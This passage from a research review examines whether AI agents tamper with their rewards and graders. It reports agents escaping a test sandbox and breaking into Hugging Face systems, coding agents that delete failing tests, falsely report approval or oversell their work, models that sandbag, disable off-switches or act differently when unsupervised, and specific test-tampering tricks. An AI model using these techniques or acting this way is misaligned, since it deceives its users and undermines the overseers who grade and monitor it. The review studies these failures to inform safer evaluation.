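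Between 8 and 13 July, the agents set up a shared message board, reached the internet and gained access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the break-in the next day. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, estimates in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. Most of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, attributes about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

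OpenAI's explanation changed as it learned more. OpenAI (2026) first said, on 21 July, that the models had broken in to get the test's solutions. Five weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that most agents already had the "flag", the secret string that answers a task, and had found a way to generate flags without exploiting the target software. They kept going because they had read about ExploitGym online and believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. METR likewise concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the grader worked, rather than to steal answers.

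OpenAI's version of the grader did not include that check, so all the extra effort brought no improvement in the score.

The agents gamed the task when they generated the flag by a shortcut. Much of what they did next was attempted tampering, because they tried to interfere with the grading process and with the records of their own actions. METR found deliberately falsified command output in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors use. The incident is strong evidence that many agents will try to tamper without being told to, but there is no evidence that they changed a score.

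Task difficulty played a large part. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. As with the lever, the less an agent can earn honestly, the more it gains from tampering, and on a task it cannot solve, any chance that tampering will work is worth taking. Greater skill could reduce this incentive by making more tasks solvable. But agents that spent more effort on reasoning were more likely to join the message board, and persistence helps an agent score well on hard benchmarks.

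OpenAI also searched the training runs behind the internal model and found that cheating and probing of the surrounding systems had increased over time. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the environment where the original was stored, copied the library and received a positive reward. OpenAI thinks such rewards may have made the model more likely to use similar techniques in July.

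That explanation fits Turner's account of how reward strengthens behaviour, but it isn't established. The model also became more capable during training, which could explain some of the increase. The evidence comes from OpenAI's own retrospective search, and METR's investigation did not cover the training runs.

The behaviour also depended heavily on the test setup. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products. The rate of tampering in a bare test environment can therefore be much higher than the rate in deployment, even for the same weights.

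### Evidence from ordinary use

Most people who use a coding agent don't send it a numerical reward, but they do judge its work, often by reading the agent's own summary. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), the AI research organization Transluce used a language model to check about 8,600 real coding sessions for two behaviours that undermine this judgement. "Monitor evasion" means weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission. "Overselling" means making overconfident, misleading or false statements about the work. A case counted as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences.

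| Source of sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| Public SWE-chat dataset | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own use | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The figure of about 2% for each behaviour comes from the public dataset alone. Across both sources, each rate is about 1.1%. The rates might differ between the sources because of the models, the tasks or the users, so neither source's rate would necessarily hold at another company. Each model also worked on a different, non-random set of tasks, so the models can't be compared fairly.

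In one session, the agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests. In others, agents merged code without authorization or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. Deleting a test comes close to reward tampering because it removes evidence the user would have used to judge the work. A misleading summary is harder to classify. It is gaming if the summary is part of the work being judged, but closer to tampering if the summary is how the user learns about the work.

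The study is also limited because a language model can misjudge a session and can detect only what appears in the transcript. The results don't establish motive, since an agent may delete a test out of confusion or because it has learned to finish tasks by any means.

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents misbehaving, drawn from software issue trackers and public forums. A language model sorted them into overlapping categories, putting 217 under reward hacking and 45 under test tampering. The model rated about 79% of all the incidents as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe.

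These numbers are not rates of misbehaviour, because nobody knows how many sessions the reports came from and people rarely post about an agent that left its tests alone. The website also describes its contents as reports, not verified events. The collection is still useful as a source of cases to investigate, and it suggests that test tampering also occurs outside laboratories.

### What isolation can fix

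Better engineering could remove many of these opportunities. A benchmark can let the agent work in one environment, copy out only the finished work, and run the tests in a clean environment that the agent has never touched. Any edits the agent made to its local copy of the tests then have no effect on the score.

Wang and colleagues tried to repair the benchmarks they had audited by pairing BenchJack with a second agent that wrote patches. The first round of patches stopped almost all the original exploits. BenchJack then looked for new ones, and in the end the share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks, all of which already had relatively secure designs. After three rounds of repair, fewer than 10% of their tasks were hackable, and BenchJack could no longer hack any on OSWorld and WebArena. Benchmarks that ran the agent and the grader in the same process needed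 a redesign.

Some graders resist attack from the start. Rajan had an agent attack 61 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science, and it failed on all of them. But a failed attack is evidence only about attackers of that strength, as the jump from 22.4% to 57.8% between two Claude models illustrates.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how a more capable agent can create its own opportunities. In its first statement, OpenAI described the test environment as "highly isolated", with network access only for installing software packages. The agents used that access to get out. Whether a reward is out of reach therefore depends partly on the agent, and a benchmark that was secure when researchers designed it may not be secure against a later model.

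Recomputing the result also does nothing to prevent gaming. Many of the wrong fixes in Rajan's training data would pass even in a clean environment because the tests do not check for the error, so designers would have to write better tests to catch them.

Isolation helps least when the grader is a person. An agent has to tell its user what it has done, and its report can affect the user's opinion of the work. *The Verification Horizon* nevertheless describes users as the most faithful verifiers, because they know what they wanted. Training on users' feedback improved the Qwen Team's model on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 percentage points on one. The Qwen Team also considers users' judgements relatively robust, because they reflect whether the work was useful.

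That seems right for a web page that visibly fails to load. It is less convincing for a security flaw that nobody notices for months, or for a test that the agent deleted but describes as converted. If the user approves the work before finding the problem, training on that approval rewards the misleading report. Developers can give users test results that the agent doesn't control, which would expose a deleted test, but they can't do this for every claim in a summary.

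### When the score already includes tampering

Suppose an agent honestly solves a share h of a benchmark's tasks and successfully tampers on a share t of the rest. Its score is

h + (1 − h)t

An agent that solves 60% of the tasks and never tampers scores 60%. One that solves 50% and tampers on 30% of the rest scores 65%, so it ranks higher despite solving fewer tasks.

If agents can raise their benchmark scores by tampering, scores could correlate with tampering even if skill had no effect on how often agents tamper. The correlation might still help predict behaviour in deployment, since an agent that tampers in one place may well do so in another. But it would not show that better optimizers tamper more, and it could vanish or reverse once somebody fixed the grader. Researchers would learn more by inspecting the runs and counting tampering separately from the score.

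This probably affects published scores much more on some benchmarks than on others. Rajan had a model check 1,344 passing patches from the public leaderboard of the coding benchmark DeepSWE, and it judged only 12 to be wrong. Across 134 submissions to SWE-bench, models passed hackable tasks 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty, but most of this gap arose because the hackable tasks were easier to pass at all.

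The effect was much larger in the Qwen Team's experiments. *The Verification Horizon* reports that, on three versions of SWE-bench, 40.22% of solutions were clean and 28.57% were hacked before the team filtered out poor tasks and began monitoring the model's behaviour. Afterwards, the rates were 60.53% and 0.56%. If these are shares of all attempts, as the wording suggests, the total score fell from about 69% to about 61% even though the share of clean solutions rose by half. Anyone comparing only the totals would therefore have chosen the model that hacked more often. The hacked solutions include gaming as well as tampering.

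## Whether stronger optimization brings more tampering in small test environments

In a small simulated environment, researchers can measure an agent's skill separately from its cheating because they know where the exploit is and can record the true reward without showing it to the agent. They can then change the agent's algorithm, size or training time while keeping everything else the same. Most of these experiments let the agent game its reward, but only a few let it tamper with the reward.

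### A hidden score beside the reward

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents nine environments on grids of at most ten by ten squares. Each has a reward that the agent observes and a performance score that it doesn't. The reward and the score differ in five environments.

Tomato Watering comes closest to reward tampering. The agent waters tomato plants by walking over them, each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step, and the reward is the number of plants that look watered. When the agent stands on one particular square, it has a bucket over its head and sees every plant as watered, so it gets the maximum reward while the plants dry out. This is tampering in the same sense as when the REALab agents carried off their registers, because the agent corrupts an input to its own reward, although Leike and colleagues classify it as reward gaming.

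"AI Safety Gridworlds" tested two algorithms that were recent at the time. A2C is a policy-gradient method that learns from what its current policy has just done. Rainbow combines several improvements to Q-learning and learns from a store of past experience. Both learned to use the bucket, which makes every tomato look watered to the agent. Both also gamed their reward in Boat Race, where the agent should sail clockwise around a track and gets 3 points for each arrow it crosses in the right direction. Instead of completing laps, they moved back and forth over one arrow.

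The choice of algorithm therefore made no difference in the environment closest to tampering. But this is a weak test of whether stronger optimization matters, because the bucket is easy to reach and both algorithms were good enough to find it. Both needed considerable tuning to maximize even the visible reward, so a weaker algorithm might have missed the bucket and looked better behaved.

### Where A2C and Rainbow differ

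The two algorithms, or versions of them, behaved differently in three other environments.

| Environment | The choice | A2C | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch | A button disables a mechanism that halts the agent in half its episodes | Presses the button | Ignores the button |
| Friend or Foe, hostile room | An opponent puts the reward in the box the agent seems less likely to pick | Picks at random and does almost as well as possible | Does reasonably well at first, then poorly |
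| Whisky and Gold | A drink worth 5 points makes most later moves random | Not tested | Drinks with its usual Q-learning update, abstains with a Sarsa update |

In the off-switch environment, a halted agent loses a point per step until the episode ends, so pressing the button that disables the off-switch brings a much higher observed return. The algorithm with the higher observed return was the one that pressed it. The difference came from the update rule, as in Langlois and Everitt's off-switch and whisky grids. Rainbow ignored the button only when it was coded to learn from the move the off-switch forced on it, rather than the move it had tried to make.

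The whisky result depended on a similar detail. Rainbow normally credits an action with the rewards of the next several steps, but Leike and colleagues had switched this feature off. They note that with three-step credit the agent quickly learns to avoid the whisky, so a standard improvement in credit assignment made the agent behave better here.

### Larger networks and longer training

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied optimization strength more systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed reward functions for simulators of road traffic, a COVID outbreak and blood-sugar control, and for the Atari game *Riverraid*. Every case involves reward gaming rather than tampering, because no agent could alter how its reward was computed.

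The main experiment varied the size of the agent's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator. As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine reward functions, and for four of those it fell abruptly at some size.

In one traffic task, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. The designers want short journeys, but the reward is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks merged, which slowed the other cars a little. Large networks stopped the car on the ramp, which kept the other cars moving fast but left the passenger stuck. This resembles the sudden switch in the lever calculation, but the cause is probably different. Parking the car always earned more reward, but the small networks failed to learn to do it.

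Pan and colleagues also tried three other ways of making an agent stronger.

| What increased | Environment | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | *Riverraid* | Rises | Rises, then falls |
| Precision of the car's acceleration | Traffic | Stays about the same | Falls |
| Share of people tested for infection | COVID | No clear change | Falls slightly |

In the last two rows, someone who watched only the observed reward would have missed the change. The *Riverraid* result is also hard to place on any single scale of optimization strength, because the true reward fell with longer training but not with larger networks.

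Stronger optimization sometimes helped. Under another *Riverraid* reward, which rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks steered better, survived longer and scored more points in the real game. One of the five declines is also debatable. In the blood-sugar simulator, larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk but used more insulin, and the true reward fell only because the researchers had defined it as the cost to a patient with little money.

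Pan and colleagues then tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted network. This method was unreliable, since every detector they list scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

### Planning further ahead

The camera experiment by Farquhar and colleagues is more direct evidence, because the exploit is tampering and a single setting controls how far ahead the agent optimizes. The agent earns 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 points for each step. Blocking the camera lets it put a second box in the hole, and the extra point offsets the penalty for a hundred steps, twice the maximum length of an episode.

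When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the overseer's approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Agents with too short a horizon failed, those with a moderate horizon did the task without tampering, and those with a long horizon tampered.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, which analyses the released data, reports that a neural network agent trained with PPO tampered in 91.5% of episodes under ordinary RL and did the intended task in 7.7%. With one-step optimization and accurate approval, the agent tampered in 0.0% of episodes and did the intended task in 99.9%.

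The follow-up also trained agents on approval from a learned model, for at most 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original. The best of these agents never tampered, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of episodes. It had learned little, so the absence of tampering is weak evidence that this training prevents it.

Even in theory, planning further ahead can reduce an agent's reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a simple decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead loses 91. The second agent acts to reach a good next step without accounting for what comes after it.

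### Language models without extra training

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the gridworlds into text and gave them to four language models. Four of the environments have no hidden score separate from the reward, so they can stand in for a benchmark the agent can't cheat. The table compares each model's average result on those four with its results on Tomato Watering.

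| Model | Average where reward and performance match | Tomato Watering, observed | Tomato Watering, hidden | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 30.4 | 7.78 | 3.78 | 4.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.0 | 13.26 | 3.41 | 9.85 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.7 | 10.72 | 3.64 | 7.08 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 15.8 | 5.01 | 5.01 | 0.00 |

The weakest model on the matched environments had no gap, but the strongest had a smaller gap than the two in the middle. Within each family, the more capable model had the larger gap. Four models are far too few to establish a trend, and the average depends heavily on one environment, where the agent must avoid lava.

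It is also unclear whether any of the models were trying to get the reward. The prompt shows the grid, the model's own symbol, the four possible moves and a short history of observations and moves. It doesn't describe the task or the reward, so a model could stand under the bucket out of curiosity or confusion. Çağatan and Zhao found a similar accident in the off-switch environment, where Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high safety score because it mistook the interruption square for an item to collect and walked into it.

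In Boat Race, more reasoning went with better behavior. Qwen3-235B-Thinking sailed the intended circuit and reached a hidden score of 48.42, close to the maximum. GPT-5-mini got stuck going back and forth over one arrow and scored 12.66, or 21.2 when set to reason harder. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored −9.06, or 21.96 when the prompt told it to complete laps. Without that instruction, its observed reward was also very low, at −19.94, so its low hidden score was hardly the result of reward gaming.

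Cheating and honest sailing earn the same observed reward in this environment, so the reward doesn't show which strategy an agent is using or give it a reason to prefer either. Each arrow adds 3 points and each step subtracts 1, so both strategies gain a net point every two steps, or 25 points in a fifty-step episode.

### Training with better credit assignment and exploration

Çağatan and Zhao then used GRPO to train smaller Qwen2.5 models (1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters) on four of the environments. Tomato Watering was not one of them, so these experiments cover gaming but not tampering.

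Before training, all four models scored very badly on both observed reward and the hidden score. Training opened a gap between the two. In Boat Race, the 7B and 14B models reached an observed reward of about 22 by going back and forth, while their hidden score ended near zero. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had almost the same observed reward, 24, but earned it by completing laps as intended.

In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut to the goal crosses a yellow square. An agent that crosses it loses 30 points from its observed score if a supervisor is present, which happens in half the episodes. The hidden score subtracts 30 points for crossing whether or not the supervisor is present. After training, two of three 7B runs reached an observed score of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10, and the 14B model reached about 40 observed and 25 hidden.

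Çağatan and Zhao describe the gap as narrower at 14B, but these rounded figures put it at 15 points for both models. The figures also suggest that the 14B model learned to take the shortcut mainly when the supervisor was absent. The goal is worth 50 points, and an agent that always takes the shortcut loses 15 of them on average, so it can't average more than 35. To reach 40, the 14B model must usually have avoided the yellow square when the supervisor was there. The 15-point gap implies that it crossed the square in nearly every episode without the supervisor. The 7B model's scores fit an agent that takes the shortcut whether or not the supervisor is there.

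By this reading, the stronger learner did better on both scores and also became more sensitive to supervision. Its hidden score had started at −62.5, so training greatly improved its true performance while teaching it to behave differently when unsupervised. (The 14B run stopped before it had fully converged, for lack of computing budget.)

Çağatan and Zhao tested several changes meant to improve learning:

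- GiGPO, a method with finer credit assignment, compares actions taken from the same state in different episodes. It converged on the same behaviour as GRPO.
- A prompt that encouraged exploration made the model look around more at first. It still settled on the shortcut, only later.
- Extending the model's memory of its own moves from two steps to ten had no effect on the outcome.
- A small bonus for randomness (an entropy bonus) also changed nothing, and a bonus ten times larger made the model's output incoherent.

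These are the kinds of advance that raise benchmark scores, but none of them reduced the gaming or clearly increased it. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the gaming to poor exploration, because the models find a rewarding strategy so quickly that they never try the safe one. That explanation seems incomplete. In Absent Supervisor, the safe route earns slightly less when the supervisor is absent because it is longer, so an agent that explored perfectly would still take the shortcut. In Boat Race, an agent that found the full circuit would earn only as much reward from it as from gaming.

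The explanation fits Island Navigation much better. There the reward matches the designers' aim, but most of the models learned to walk into the water because ending the episode early loses fewer points than wandering. One 14B run reached the goal instead. Stronger optimization can fix a failure that the reward penalizes, but there is less reason to expect it to fix one that the reward encourages.

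### When the agent can edit the test

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trained language models in a small environment that allowed tampering. The model gets a few numbers and has to combine them to reach a target. One file contains the puzzle and a space for the answer, another contains the test, and the model can rewrite both. Training rewards whatever passes the rewritten test, while the researchers separately check the answer against the original puzzle.

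Of eight models trained with GRPO, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The others, including the larger Qwen3-8B, got better at arithmetic instead. The 3B model cheated in about 60% of its final answers, always by changing the target to a number it could reach. This is a mild form of tampering, since the test reads its target from the file the model edited.

A small share of cheating examples in the training data used before RL affected cheating much more than model size did. Khalifa and colleagues first trained the models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which about 1.2% happened to cheat. After the same RL as before, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 96.3% of its answers, nearly always by making the test accept anything. When they removed the cheating examples and repeated the training, its cheating stayed near zero and it solved about 78%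 of the puzzles.

The optimizer, reward and opportunity were the same in both cases. This supports Turner's claim that reward strengthens habits the policy already has. Model size may still matter once the habit exists. The smaller models mostly cheated less after this preparation, but Llama3.1-8B hardly cheated at all.

Tampering also depends on the training signal. In the same environment, *Right in the Right Way* (2026) found that RL on the editable test alone quickly taught a model to stop doing the arithmetic. The paper adds a second reward from a network that learns to distinguish the model's answers from human demonstrations. This discouraged cheating somewhat, perhaps because edited tests are easy to recognize as the model's work.

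### Rewards that depend on what the agent would do

In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues study environments that can run a copy of the agent and base the reward on what the copy does in some other situation. These "extended environments" test whether ordinary scores can reveal how an agent would act elsewhere, though none of them involves tampering.

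In one of them, a button appears in a quarter of the steps. Pressing it earns 1 point and leaving it alone loses 1. When there is no button, the environment checks whether the agent would have pressed one, and takes away a point if so or adds a point if not. An agent that presses with probability q therefore averages

0.25(2q − 1) + 0.75(1 − 2q) = 0.5 − q

points per step. Never pressing earns 0.5, always pressing loses 0.5, and tossing a coin breaks even. The table shows the results over 100,000 steps, with the pressing rate that each score implies if the rate had been constant.

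| Algorithm | Average reward per step | Implied pressing rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | −0.242 | 74% |
| Q-learning | −0.449 | 95% |
| DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) | −0.467 | 97% |
| A2C | −0.498 | 99.8% |

All four algorithms did worse than a coin toss. Each learned to collect the reward available to it, and the one that learned this most thoroughly did worst. Their ranking also didn't match their sophistication, since plain Q-learning beat two newer methods.

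Alexander and colleagues also prove that two agents can behave identically in every ordinary environment and still earn different rewards in an extended one. For example, one agent always takes action a. Another does the same, except that it would take action b if it found that it had just taken b. That never happens, so only an environment that simulates the situation can distinguish them. The two lever agents with perfect scores differed in a similar way, although an agent in deployment may well come across a live lever, whereas the situation in the proof can never occur.

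### How far the results carry to larger agents

In most of these environments, the agent can reach the exploit in a few moves and try it repeatedly without anyone stepping in. A coding agent may need a long series of correct steps to tamper with a well-protected grader, and a failed attempt could get it shut down. Small environments are therefore better evidence about which learning rules make an exploit more likely than about how often a large agent would use one.

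Leike and colleagues suggest treating their gridworlds as minimal checks, since an algorithm that fails in them is unlikely to be safe in a complicated setting, but one that passes may still be unsafe. The claim about failure is reasonable for an algorithm trained from scratch to maximize reward. It is less convincing for a language model, which might fail because it misreads the map. In one episode, GPT-5-mini miscounted its column and walked into lava instead of through a gap.

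Language models also bring habits from earlier training, and small environments can exaggerate or miss these habits. Both older algorithms found the bucket in Tomato Watering, but six of eight language models never changed an editable test during RL. Artificial preparation can instead make models more likely to tamper. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* warns that the training sequence behind Denison and colleagues' reward-tampering result may not arise naturally.

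There is some direct evidence that learned cheating transfers to other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues took models that had learned to cheat on number puzzles and tested them on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that did so by cheating rose from 4% before this training to 41% after it for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. However, the cheating took a different form on HumanEval. The models mostly wrote the expected answers into their code, which games the tests without altering them.

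## Whether training teaches language models to work for the grader

A model that cheats on number puzzles and then on programming problems may have learned a few tricks that work on both. It may also have learned a more general habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. A model could learn this habit in training that gave it no chance to tamper. Its benchmark scores would rise and no one would see it cheat, but it might still be more likely to tamper once it could reach its reward channel.

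### Setting the grader against the user

Graders mostly reward what developers want, so a model that works for the grader usually acts like one that works for the developers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. The team was from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

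The simplest method would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but a model may disbelieve an odd claim there or take it for a test. In one trial, GPT-5.5 noticed the conflict between the grader and the user, decided it was a test, and wrote the code the user would prefer.

The team therefore used synthetic document finetuning, which continues a model's training on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals that all treat some claim as true. These documents described only what various parties preferred on trivial points of Python style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. They did not describe AI models following those preferences, because a model might then have copied the behaviour.

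A single claim about what the grader rewards is not enough to test whether a model seeks reward. If a model reads that the grader rewards comprehensions and starts writing more of them, it may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem in early experiments. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and started using comprehensions.

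In the final method, each model reads about two parties that want opposite things. One copy of the model learns that the grader G prefers a feature f and that another party D prefers its opposite, ¬f. A second copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of a copy's answers that have the feature, the measure is

Δ = logit R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − logit R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

where logit R = log(R / (1 − R)), the logarithm of the odds. A model that likes comprehensions for its own reasons will write them equally often in both cases, so Δ will be zero. A positive Δ means that the grader's preference outweighs D's.

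Because of the logarithm, a change of the same number of percentage points counts for more when a feature is very rare or very common. A rise from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, so it counts for more than a rise from 50% to 60%. To avoid infinite values, the researchers add one imaginary answer with the feature and one without it to each count.

The other party was either the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, an invented EU law on code style. The team also compared these three with each other.

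### Models with known aims

Højmark and colleagues first tried their measure on models whose aims they had chosen, to check that it didn't always point to the grader. They finetuned three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, with one version trained to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. To make the training examples, they had the original model play each role, then removed mentions of the role-playing instruction from its reasoning.

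On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party every time. For example, when the documents set the grader against the users, the grader-pleasing version's use of comprehensions changed by 81 percentage points between the two sets of documents. On three other coding tests, the measure also worked for the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing versions, but the user-pleasing version seemed to lean slightly towards the grader.

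The researchers attribute the result to that version of the model rather than to the measure. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and the user-pleasing training had been least effective, though it did move the result in the right direction. This explanation is plausible, but it suggests that the measure is better at comparing two versions of a model than at identifying whom a single model serves.

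### Four checkpoints of o3

The main experiment made this kind of comparison using four checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, versions saved at different points in training. All four came from an RL run meant only to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. The team finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every combination of party pair, style feature (three in all) and direction (two), and gave them 14 coding tests.

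On average, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly, whichever party the documents set against it. The results for pairs that left out the grader changed comparatively little. If the later checkpoints had simply been better at absorbing documents, they should have become more responsive to every party. Højmark and colleagues also considered whether longer reasoning gave the later checkpoints more chances to recall the documents, and concluded that neither this nor several other explanations could account for the shift toward the grader.

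The rise was clear on the short Python tasks and on a test that involved breaking a promise, but smaller and less certain on a test that mixed coding with moral dilemmas and on a more realistic set of programming exercises. The models may have recalled the documents less often on the last two, or they may have a weaker tendency to work for the grader in such settings. The second possibility would make the finding less worrying for ordinary software work.

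Using a comprehension is harmless, so the team also wrote documents about honesty. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that insists on honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership insists on finishing the task at all costs. Each model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task.

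| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68.

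The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before reading any of the documents, so they did not teach it to do so. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after reading either set, perhaps because all the documents drew attention to honesty. A second test, in which the model could avoid a penalty by falsifying reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

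A model like the late checkpoint might tamper with a test when the grader appeared to score only the result, and leave the test alone when tampering seemed likely to lose points. This is an inference, because the experiment measured willingness to break a promise, and breaking it gave the model no control over how anyone scored its work.

The evidence of a rise is also limited. It comes from a single training run of one model family, mostly on short coding tasks, and the checkpoints had not yet received the safety training given to released models. Finetuning may also change more than the model's beliefs. The team had to revise its documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a small Δ in another model might mean only that the documents had failed.

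Implanted beliefs may also affect some behaviours more than others. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as helpful to developers. The training did not prevent the wider misbehaviour that can follow when a model learns to reward hack.

### What o3 wrote about its graders

The model's written reasoning is a separate source of evidence. In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied part of the same o3 run. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about rewards, grading or monitoring outside the scenario the model was given, such as wondering whether hidden tests will catch a shortcut.

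Metagaming became more common during the run, on tests of both ability and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). The model also searched its surroundings for a grader more often. On the alignment tests, the share of answers that mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the run included no alignment training. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, because in the test with falsified reports, metagaming increased steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

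The amount of metagaming depended on what the model stood to gain. In one test, the model learned that scoring above a threshold would prevent its deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. Its reasoning about being evaluated increased sharply during training. There was no such increase when a low score would prevent deployment instead.

The model did not always behave worse when it thought more about the grader. In a test where it could lie to a safety board about its earlier answers, it considered more theories about what would earn reward as the run went on, but it lied about as often at the end as at the start. Similarly, when Højmark and colleagues put information about graders directly into the prompt, the two checkpoints they compared discussed the grader in 30% and 32% of transcripts, a much smaller difference than the one they found with their finetuning method.

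Schoen and Nitishinskaya also report that successful reward hacking remained very rare across all the training environments during this period. If so, o3 became more responsive to its grader without often being rewarded for cheating. This is the best evidence so far that ordinary progress in training can be a warning sign of tampering. The evidence would be stronger if cheating had been impossible, because some cheats may have gone unnoticed and even a few rewarded ones could have had an effect.

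Safety training had mixed results. By the time OpenAI released o3, metagaming in the falsified-reports test had fallen from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the test that rewarded doing badly, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether the improvement in the first test came from better motives or from the model no longer writing down its thoughts about the grader.

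Models can keep track of a grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite two reports by Anthropic on its own models. In the first, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In the second, Claude Fable 5 earned less reward in training when researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader, which suggests it had been using that representation to score well.

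Visible metagaming is rare in everyday use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

### Models that learned to overwrite their tests

Højmark and colleagues also applied their measure to two models that had learned to tamper. Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, on coding tasks where any solution that passed the unit tests earned reward, and both models learned to edit the test files.

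On short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader on comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. None of the documents mentioned editing tests, so the models had learned something broader than test editing. Redwood's impression was that gpt-oss-120b took up reward-seeking faster and more openly than Kimi K2.5, which fits its larger increase.

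This experiment shows that rewarding a model for tampering can make it more of a reward-seeker. But whether benchmarks predict tampering depends on whether a model that has become a reward-seeker through honest training will tamper when it gets the chance, which the study did not test.

Either tendency can also occur without the other. A shorter account by the same team, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the example of a model that marks every difficult test as one to skip. The model may do this out of habit, without considering reward. A reward-seeker may behave well if it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour.

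### Whether one kind of cheating leads to another

In a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, training on increasingly gameable tasks very rarely led language models to rewrite their own reward function. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, the behaviour persisted after both retraining against the earlier kinds of gaming and harmlessness training. Gaming can therefore lead to tampering that is hard to remove.

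MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model knowledge of several ways to cheat, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents, and then trained it with RL on coding tasks that Anthropic uses for its real models. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated tests, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Their coding tasks allowed three cheats:

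- ending the test program early with a signal that means success
- returning an object that claims to be equal to anything
- adding a settings file that makes the testing software report every test as passed

The first and third are plainly tampering. The second arguably is too, because the submitted object controls the result of the comparison meant to check it.

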